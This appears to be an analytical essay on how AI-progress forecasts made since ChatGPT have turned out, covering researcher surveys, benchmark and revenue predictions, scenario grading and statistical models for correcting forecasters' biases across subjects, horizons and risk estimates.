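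This calculation has its own weakness, because it treats a milestone nobody attempted as one that AI failed to reach. It also stops in 2023. The longest forecasts in the survey included 35 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for university students, and 50 years for it to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In 2023 those milestones provided almost no evidence of bias, because almost any forecaster would have expected AI to reach them later. A ruling in 2026 that AI had reached the theorem milestone would add an error of ln(50/10), or +1.6, more than twice as large as any of the 11 errors calculated from Alexander's dates.

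## How AI forecasts made after ChatGPT are turning out

AI researchers brought their most quoted forecast forward sharply in the year after ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey of researchers, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. Respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast wait fell from 37 years to 24, a drop of 0.43 on the log scale.

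Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, though 11 of the dates moved later. The wording of the question still made more difference than the year of the survey. Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% date for human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put it 34 years away, a gap of 0.69 in natural log units.

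*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the move from 2061 to 2047 reflects new evidence or the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. New evidence seems more likely. The 2023 forecast was 24 years ahead, which fits the habit, but the 2016 and 2022 forecasts were 45 and 37 years ahead. Respondents would have had to acquire the habit within a single year, when AI was also visibly improving. A change in who answered could also have contributed, since the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect.

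### A famous problem in mathematics

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They put it 27 years away. In the next survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for this task, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The expected wait was therefore no shorter than a year earlier.

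*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of these prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The log timing error as of that date is about +2.8 for the December 2024 survey and +2.2 for the 2023 survey.

A looser reading of the question gives an even earlier date. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". By August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) had found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Not all of those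 problems had been solved, but the review lists 50 old ones with a full solution. So the researchers misjudged the pace of the whole field, not just the timing of the Navier–Stokes result.

As with the milestones that ChatGPT reached, an analyst still shouldn't correct the same researchers' other forecasts by this much. This is one task out of 39, and it attracts attention because it came early.

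Other forecasts did better or worse depending on the period they covered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which was on the right side of 50%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

### One-year forecasts for 2025

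Forecasts for a fixed date give a more balanced picture. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers from 421 people. The table gives their median forecasts. Revenue is annualised (the latest month's revenue times twelve).

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
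|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
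| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Measuring errors in percentage points understates those near the top of the scale, so log odds give a better comparison. In log odds, the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified (−0.55) is about as large as the underestimate on OSWorld (+0.57). The average error across the four benchmarks scored in per cent is +0.27, with a standard error of 0.34, so these results don't reveal a general bias.

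The respondents also had different information. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Some respondents had already answered, and others answered later but still reasoned from the older scores, because the organisers took several weeks to update them. The median combines these forecasts, so part of its accuracy may be luck.

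Respondents' written reasons help explain the miss on Cybench. Many stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The largest miss was on revenue, where the outcome was nearly twice the forecast, a log ratio of 0.64. About half of that came from the questionnaire's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which from the correct starting figure gives a forecast of $22 billion and a log ratio of 0.33. An analyst should count only that 0.33 as possible bias, since a correct starting figure would have removed the rest.

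The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. But three related outcomes are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

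### The expert panel's first outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better source for recalibration because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Since mid-2025 the institute has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. An analyst who corrects each expert by the median's bias may therefore adjust many of them in the wrong direction.

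Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later. Todd, a panel member, compared some of its shorter-term forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
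| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

The programming forecast went out of date fastest. Experts surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 expected the best score to reach 33% only at the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five solved, and the experts' 14% means about two. The experts' forecast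 was clearly too low, but solving a few more or fewer problems would change the size of the error a great deal.

The software measure comes from METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the record for an AI model was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts had expected the record to take until the end of December to reach 3.4 hours, but most of that increase happened before the survey closed.

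All but one of these comparisons have the same weakness as the early scoring of the 2022 researcher survey. The questions about 2026 don't close until 31 December, so only forecasts that were too low can have been proved wrong so far. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The only closed question in the table is the share of work done with AI, which the forecast underestimated by a log ratio of 0.35.

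AI is close to reaching another milestone earlier than forecast. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. By July 2026 the best AI systems were about level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

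The panel's forecasts about general capability will take much longer to test. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

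### Forecasters who expected more than happened

At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

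If events move at 65% of the forecast pace, every wait is 1/0.65 times as long as forecast, and the log timing error is ln 0.65, or −0.43. At 75% of the forecast pace, the error is −0.29. An analyst who fully corrected for these biases would lengthen a ten-year forecast to about 15 or 13 years. For the researchers who expected a famous mathematics problem to remain unsolved until 2054, the correction would shorten the forecast.

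Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually arrived in six to 18 months, an error between zero and −1.1.

The average for *AI 2027* combines very different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories, which gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. For the length of software tasks that AI can complete, they found a pace of 104% when they compared events with the model behind the scenario, and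 66% when they used their originally published graph, which contained an error.

It is also debatable whether a scenario should count as a forecast with a 50% chance of coming true early or late. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median. Waiting times usually have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely date comes before the median even for a forecaster with no bias. If the log of the wait follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

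most likely wait = median wait × e^(−σ²).

With a σ of 0.66, the most likely wait is 65% of the median wait. That difference would explain the whole shortfall in pace even if the median were unbiased. Analysts correcting Lifland's or Kokotajlo's forecasts should therefore use errors in their stated medians and leave out the scenario.

### When forecasters have already corrected themselves

Double correction happens when an analyst corrects a forecast for a bias that the forecaster has already removed.

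Suppose that an expert's old bias was b, that the expert has since removed a share c of it, and that the analyst corrects the next forecast by w × b. The bias that remains is

(1 − c − w) × b.

The best w is 1 − c, and any w above 2(1 − c) makes the forecast worse than no correction would. For example, an expert's four errors average +0.6, and the analyst shrinks that average to +0.4 because the record is short.

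| Share of the bias that the expert has removed | Bias before the analyst's correction | Bias after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| One third | +0.4 | 0 |
| Two thirds | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| All | 0 | −0.4 |

The correction doesn't improve the forecast if the expert has already removed two thirds of the bias. If the expert has removed all of it, the correction shortens a sound forecast of ten years to 6.7 years.

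Todd describes this kind of learning in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can climb. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

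The two trends on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 8.3 and 15.5 points a year. A forecaster who averaged them would have expected a rise of 11.9 points, which is 3.6 too low for a year on the new, faster trend. If the forecaster then adopted the new trend and an analyst still added 3.6 points for the old error, the corrected forecast would be a rise of 19.1 points. That forecast would have done well, since the record rose from 154 in January 2026 to 174 in November, but only by luck, because the forecaster had already stopped making the mistake that the analyst was correcting. In another year on trend, the corrected forecast would have been 3.6 points too high.

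Ajeya Cotra's record shows how the same procedure can go wrong. Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In a review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast of $17 billion had been far too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the capabilities index would reach 169 by the end of the year. An analyst correcting for her high benchmark forecasts in 2025 might have cut her predicted gain from 15 points to 12, giving 166. The index reached 174 before the end of the year, so the correction would already have increased her error from 5 points to 8.

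Her other forecasts for 2026 were also too cautious. She had given AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by December, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these forecasts on 13 August, with 60% of the period gone. By then AI had managed roughly four of the ten tasks, including the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and, less certainly, a publishable mathematics paper. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, a log timing error of +0.26 to +0.41.

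The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had taken a more conservative view, tracked their median dates for an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved theirs earlier at the start of 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again. An analyst who moved the new dates later because events in 2025 had progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted would be correcting for evidence that the forecasters had already taken into account.

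The expert panel best shows how unevenly people adjust. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer and 11% moved down by more than that, so no single value of c could describe them all.

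Superforecasters underestimated AI most in the 2022 tournament, and they have since revised their forecasts more than the experts have. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expect 2030, and their median date for general intelligence is also slightly earlier. Because superforecasters' dates are now the earlier ones, an analyst who still shortened their timelines more than the experts' would widen the gap between the two groups.

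Analysts can see a forecaster's revisions immediately, whereas they can measure errors only once the outcome is known. If an expert has brought a date forward by more than recent news would justify, some of the old bias has probably gone, though it is hard to judge how much the news justified. A forecaster may also adjust on one subject and not on another. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 brought their forecast for human-level AI forward by 13 years, yet the next year's respondents still put a famous mathematical proof about three decades away.

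### How much the panels, questions and ceilings explain

The 2022 tournament's benchmark forecasts, made before ChatGPT, were much too low, while the AI Digest's later forecasts for 2025 were close on average. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters have largely stopped underestimating benchmarks. The AI Digest's respondents had mostly come across the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030.

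FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest's respondents, who were newsletter readers, predicted 40% for the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd's forecast for the expert panel was only 32%, even though its target date was a year later, the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower still. The panel's experts and superforecasters are the closest match for the participants in the 2022 tournament, and their forecasts are still too low on the benchmarks checked so far. The apparent improvement after ChatGPT may be due more to a change in who was forecasting than to a change in anyone's bias.

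In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

On some questions, groups with very different outlooks missed in the same direction. The AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Both underestimated revenue, as did Cotra and the panel's superforecasters. For these measures, an analyst can better predict whether a forecast will be too high or too low from the subject of the question than from the forecaster's general optimism.

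How a forecast turns out can also depend on the question's exact terms. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because the models had already been released. A slightly broader question would have resolved yes, surprisingly early.

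A benchmark's ceiling also affects whether forecasts turn out too high or too low. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so the highest score a model could fairly reach is 90% to 95%. The outcome could therefore exceed the 88% forecast by at most 7 points, but it could fall short by 16, since o3 had already scored 71.7%. This asymmetry explains some of the difference between the forecast errors on this benchmark and on Cybench, where the forecast left 38 points of room above it. Measuring errors in log odds reduces the problem but can't remove it if the real ceiling is below 100%.

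Forecast errors also stop being useful once a benchmark's scores are close to the maximum. The top FrontierMath score was 94% in September 2026, three points below Todd's forecast for 2030. No forecast for 2027 can now be far too low, even if the forecaster greatly underestimates AI. To keep tracking forecasters' errors, an analyst has to switch to a harder test, on which none of these forecasters has a history.

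## Whether a correction carries over to other subjects, longer horizons and risk estimates

An analyst who wants to correct an expert's forecast for a new benchmark or an election may have no record of the expert's past errors on that subject. Errors on other subjects can substitute for them to the extent that the expert is biased in the same way across subjects. Errors on software benchmarks could correct the expert's forecasts about anything if the expert had a single bias, but only forecasts about software benchmarks if each subject had its own. Most forecasters probably fall somewhere in between.

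### A separate bias for each subject

A hierarchical model, which earlier let biases differ between periods, can also let them differ between subjects. The bias in subject j is

b(j) = m + d(j),

where m ~ N(0, κ²) is the expert's common bias and d(j) ~ N(0, ω²) is the amount by which subject j departs from it. Suppose the expert has n(j) errors in that subject, with average ē(j) and noise of variance v. The estimated bias is then

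w(j) × ē(j) + (1 − w(j)) × M, where w(j) = ω² / (ω² + v/n(j)).

M is the estimate of the common bias. Each subject contributes to it with weight p(j) = 1/(ω² + v/n(j)), so that

M = Σ p(j) ē(j) / (1/κ² + Σ p(j)).

A subject with a long record relies mostly on its own errors, while one with a short record moves towards M.

Suppose an expert has 16 log timing errors on benchmarks, averaging +0.6, and one on politics, of −0.2. If v is 0.5 and κ² and ω² are each 0.125, the total prior variance is 0.25, as in the earlier examples, and M is +0.22. Within their own subjects, the benchmark errors get a weight of 0.8 and the political error gets 0.2.

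| Assumption | Bias on benchmarks | Ten years becomes | Bias on politics | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated biases | +0.53 | 5.9 years | −0.07 | 10.7 years |
| Hierarchical model | +0.52 | 5.9 years | +0.14 | 8.7 years |
| One bias for everything | +0.49 | 6.1 years | +0.49 | 6.1 years |

The choice of model hardly affects the benchmark forecast, but it moves the political one by more than four years.

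For a subject with no error data, the estimate is M. With only the 16 benchmark errors, M is +0.27, which corrects ten years to 7.7. The standard deviation of the new subject's bias falls only from 0.50 to 0.44. A longer benchmark record wouldn't help much, because the share of the benchmark bias that carries over can't exceed κ²/(κ² + ω²), which is one half here.

That ratio is the correlation between an expert's biases in two subjects, and one expert's record is far too short to estimate it. A panel helps if its members have forecast several subjects. It also makes it possible to account for errors that nearly everyone makes on a given subject, such as underestimating AI companies' revenue for 2025. If an expert has never forecast revenue, other people's errors on revenue may be a better guide than the expert's own errors on benchmarks.

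The model also works only if a positive error means much the same thing in every subject. "Faster than forecast" makes sense for test scores and the date of a new law, but it has no obvious meaning for which party will win an election.

### Nardo's argument about politics and economics

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market), argues that some well-known AI forecasters' reputations may not hold for the questions that now matter most. These forecasters earned their reputations when the course of AI depended mainly on technical progress. Their edge came from extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, believing the result even when it sounded like science fiction, and reasoning about how AI systems might become misaligned.

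Nardo thinks politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens. The open questions include whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race, whether job losses will cause a populist backlash and against whom, and whether tension over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips. None of these has a straight trend line to extend, and methods that work for technical progress can give the wrong answer.

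The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. Nardo says most of its technical claims held up. Chatbots arrived, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps with their own technology, and AI that shifted people's political views. He has since said that he "basically missed" on propaganda and was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. Nardo sees a similar pattern in *AI 2027*, in which China centralises its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

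Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario alone during a weekend workshop and looked five years ahead. Nardo attributes the loss of precision to the growing importance of subjects that are hard to forecast. The loss of precision is weaker evidence than the list of misses. Describing one course of events without ranges doesn't necessarily mean the author knew more, and the later team may just have been more careful to state its uncertainty.

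### How the 2021 scenario scored

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims that the scenario made about 2022 to 2024.

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The printed totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) This is a strong record for a scenario written before ChatGPT, especially since Kokotajlo meant it as one plausible course of events, not a list of predictions. But the grading took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and one commenter called a claim marked wrong, that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots' growth slowed, "completely on the money".

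The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, which supports Nardo, but didn't count them separately. A count would depend on which claims are classed as technical. One of the most impressive hits was the claim that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year. Nardo lists it among the scenario's mostly technical successes, but it could equally count as economic. One of the worst misses was the claim that the chip shortage would ease because the industry had built many new factories, which is as much about industry as about society.

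The scenario was more accurate on technical subjects but still biased on them. The grader found it too cautious about AI's capabilities, so its errors there were mostly positive. Propaganda fell short of the forecast, so that error was negative. An analyst who applied the technical correction to propaganda would have forecast an even bigger surge.

But errors in political forecasts don't have a consistent sign either. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Counted from August 2021, the log timing errors are about +0.9 for the export controls and +1.1 for Diplomacy, so in this case the political error was about as large as the technical one and in the same direction.

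Other forecasts don't divide neatly into technical successes and political failures. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The grader thinks this error weakens the essay's geopolitical argument, but the prediction itself was about technology and competition between companies.

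Sometimes the economic part of a forecast is the accurate one. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of *AI 2027* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models of AI timelines. Both models were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but far off on algorithms. Algorithms improved by 200% a year, which on a log scale is about four times as fast as the 30% assumed in the models. An analyst correcting such a model should change the assumption about algorithms and leave spending alone, because a correction to the final date would lump the inaccurate assumption together with the accurate ones.

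### A million forecasts on many subjects

Kokotajlo's scenario is one person's work, graded by a few readers. In October 2026, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published a much larger study in *PNAS*, with enough data to compare subjects properly. The team analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus and from Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where people trade on the outcomes of events. The questions covered 12 subjects and ten years.

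The study's abstract, reproduced in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), reports that the forecasts were very well calibrated overall, across platforms and many subjects. Closer analysis found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas. According to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report on the study, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the probability of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated that of events connected with elections.

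The bias, measured as outcome minus forecast, is negative for conflict, international relations and technology, and positive for elections. An analyst who pooled all million questions would conclude that no correction was needed. As in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, a small average bias can result from larger biases that cancel out.

Applying the technology result to AI would be a mistake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that methods that work in other fields seem to fail on AI. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September. A downward correction for technology questions would have lowered the 5% and made the forecast worse. "Technology"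 is a broad category on prediction markets, and the forecasts within it about AI capabilities seem to be too low rather than too high.

So the analyst may need more than two levels: a bias common to all subjects, a technology bias centered on the common one, an AI bias centered on the technology bias, and a benchmark bias centered on the AI bias. Each extra level makes the model more realistic but leaves fewer forecast errors for estimating that level.

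The platforms' errors are also those of crowds, and individual experts in the same subject may make different ones. Some organisations already make corrections for a particular group and subject. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives experts' median forecasts for six political events alongside versions adjusted by a "pessimism calibration". That adjustment would make little sense for the same experts' views on software benchmarks.

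### From short forecasts to long ones

An expert's bias may differ between short and long forecasts on the same subject. Suppose an expert repeatedly expects milestones in 18 months and they arrive in 12, a log timing error of ln 1.5, or +0.41. If the expert misjudges the pace of progress, the same ratio should apply to longer forecasts, and a forecast of 12 years should be corrected to eight. If the expert's information is just six months out of date, it should be corrected to 11.5. A record of only 18-month forecasts fits both explanations equally well.

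Long forecasts also depend on events that hardly affect short ones. A new law or a blockade of Taiwan is unlikely to change next year's best benchmark score by much, but over ten years either could matter more than the quality of the algorithms. Nardo's worry about politics therefore also applies to long-range technical forecasts.

The grades for the 2021 scenario fit this, though only weakly. The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. If accuracy didn't depend on the year, chance alone would still produce a 2022 result at least this good about one time in ten. Some of the 2022 claims were also easy, such as the claim that hype was building.

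The *PNAS* study is more encouraging. According to NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a question's life, when much of the information was still missing. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people were better at telling which events would happen. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, covers horizons from hours to years, according to its abstract. But ten years of data cannot contain the outcome of a 20-year forecast, and good calibration averaged over 12 subjects is weak evidence of how well calibrated long-range AI forecasts are.

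The simplest way to handle this is to treat short and long forecasts as two subjects in the hierarchical model. McAlinn and West could leave their models for different horizons unlinked because they had decades of outcomes for each. An analyst correcting 20-year AI forecasts has no outcomes for them, and so must either use some information from the short forecasts or make no correction.

### What a timing error does to a risk estimate

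Risk estimates are a further difficulty because they combine several judgements that can be wrong in different directions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%.

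Participants then estimated how this risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In that case the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. Most participants expected AI to reach this threshold only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who predicted in January 2025 that it would take until January 2030 would have a log timing error of ln(5/0.25), or +3.0.

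It is tempting to conclude that the experts underestimated the risk of an epidemic. To see what actually follows, the analyst has to keep three quantities apart:

- the arrival date, when AI reaches the capability;
- the conditional risk, the yearly probability of an epidemic given that AI has the capability;
- the overall risk, the yearly probability of an epidemic before anyone knows whether AI will have it.

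If P is the probability that AI has the capability by the relevant date, r₁ the conditional risk, and r₀ the risk without the capability, then

overall risk = P × r₁ + (1 − P) × r₀.

With an overall risk of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5%, P can't have been more than 20%, because r₀ would otherwise be negative. This treats the medians as if they were one person's answers, which is only roughly right. Once AI has reached the threshold, P is 1 and the overall risk equals the conditional risk.

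Now compare two invented experts who both gave a 10% chance that AI would reach the threshold in time.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the capability | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| Risk with the capability | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Overall risk when P is 10% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Overall risk once AI has the capability | 1.5% | 0.4% |

A and B began with the same overall risk estimate and made the same timing error, but correcting it multiplies A's estimate by five and raises B's by only a third. The error affects P, and it provides no direct evidence on whether 1.5% or 0.4% is the better conditional risk.

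Waiting for outcomes won't settle that question soon. A year without an epidemic is 99.6% probable under B's figure and 98.5% under A's, so it favours B by a factor of only 1.011. It would take about 100 such years to favour B by three to one.

The conditional risk also depends on what people do about the danger. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Whether governments pass such a law is a political question, and Nardo thinks AI forecasters have a weaker record on those.

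Alexander explains that a forecast conditional on an event differs from a forecast of what the event will cause. An economy may be in worse shape after one party wins because it was already weak, which helped that party win. Experts asked to imagine AI matching virologists by early 2026 may likewise have imagined AI advancing quickly in many other ways. Some of the rise to 1.5% could reflect that broader progress rather than the virology skill itself.

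### An error in the other direction

A later experiment tested something much closer to the conditional risk. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and minimal instructions to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the experiment, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

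| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. In log odds, the median error was −1.9 for the group with AI and −0.7 for the group without. Part of the error therefore came from misjudging how well novices would do in a laboratory without AI, but most of it came from misjudging how much AI would help them.

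These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the lab, whereas participants in the earlier study had underestimated how well it would do on a written virology test. The two errors don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. But an analyst who had learned from the Virology Capabilities Test that biologists underestimate AI, and had raised the 27% forecast accordingly, would have made it less accurate.

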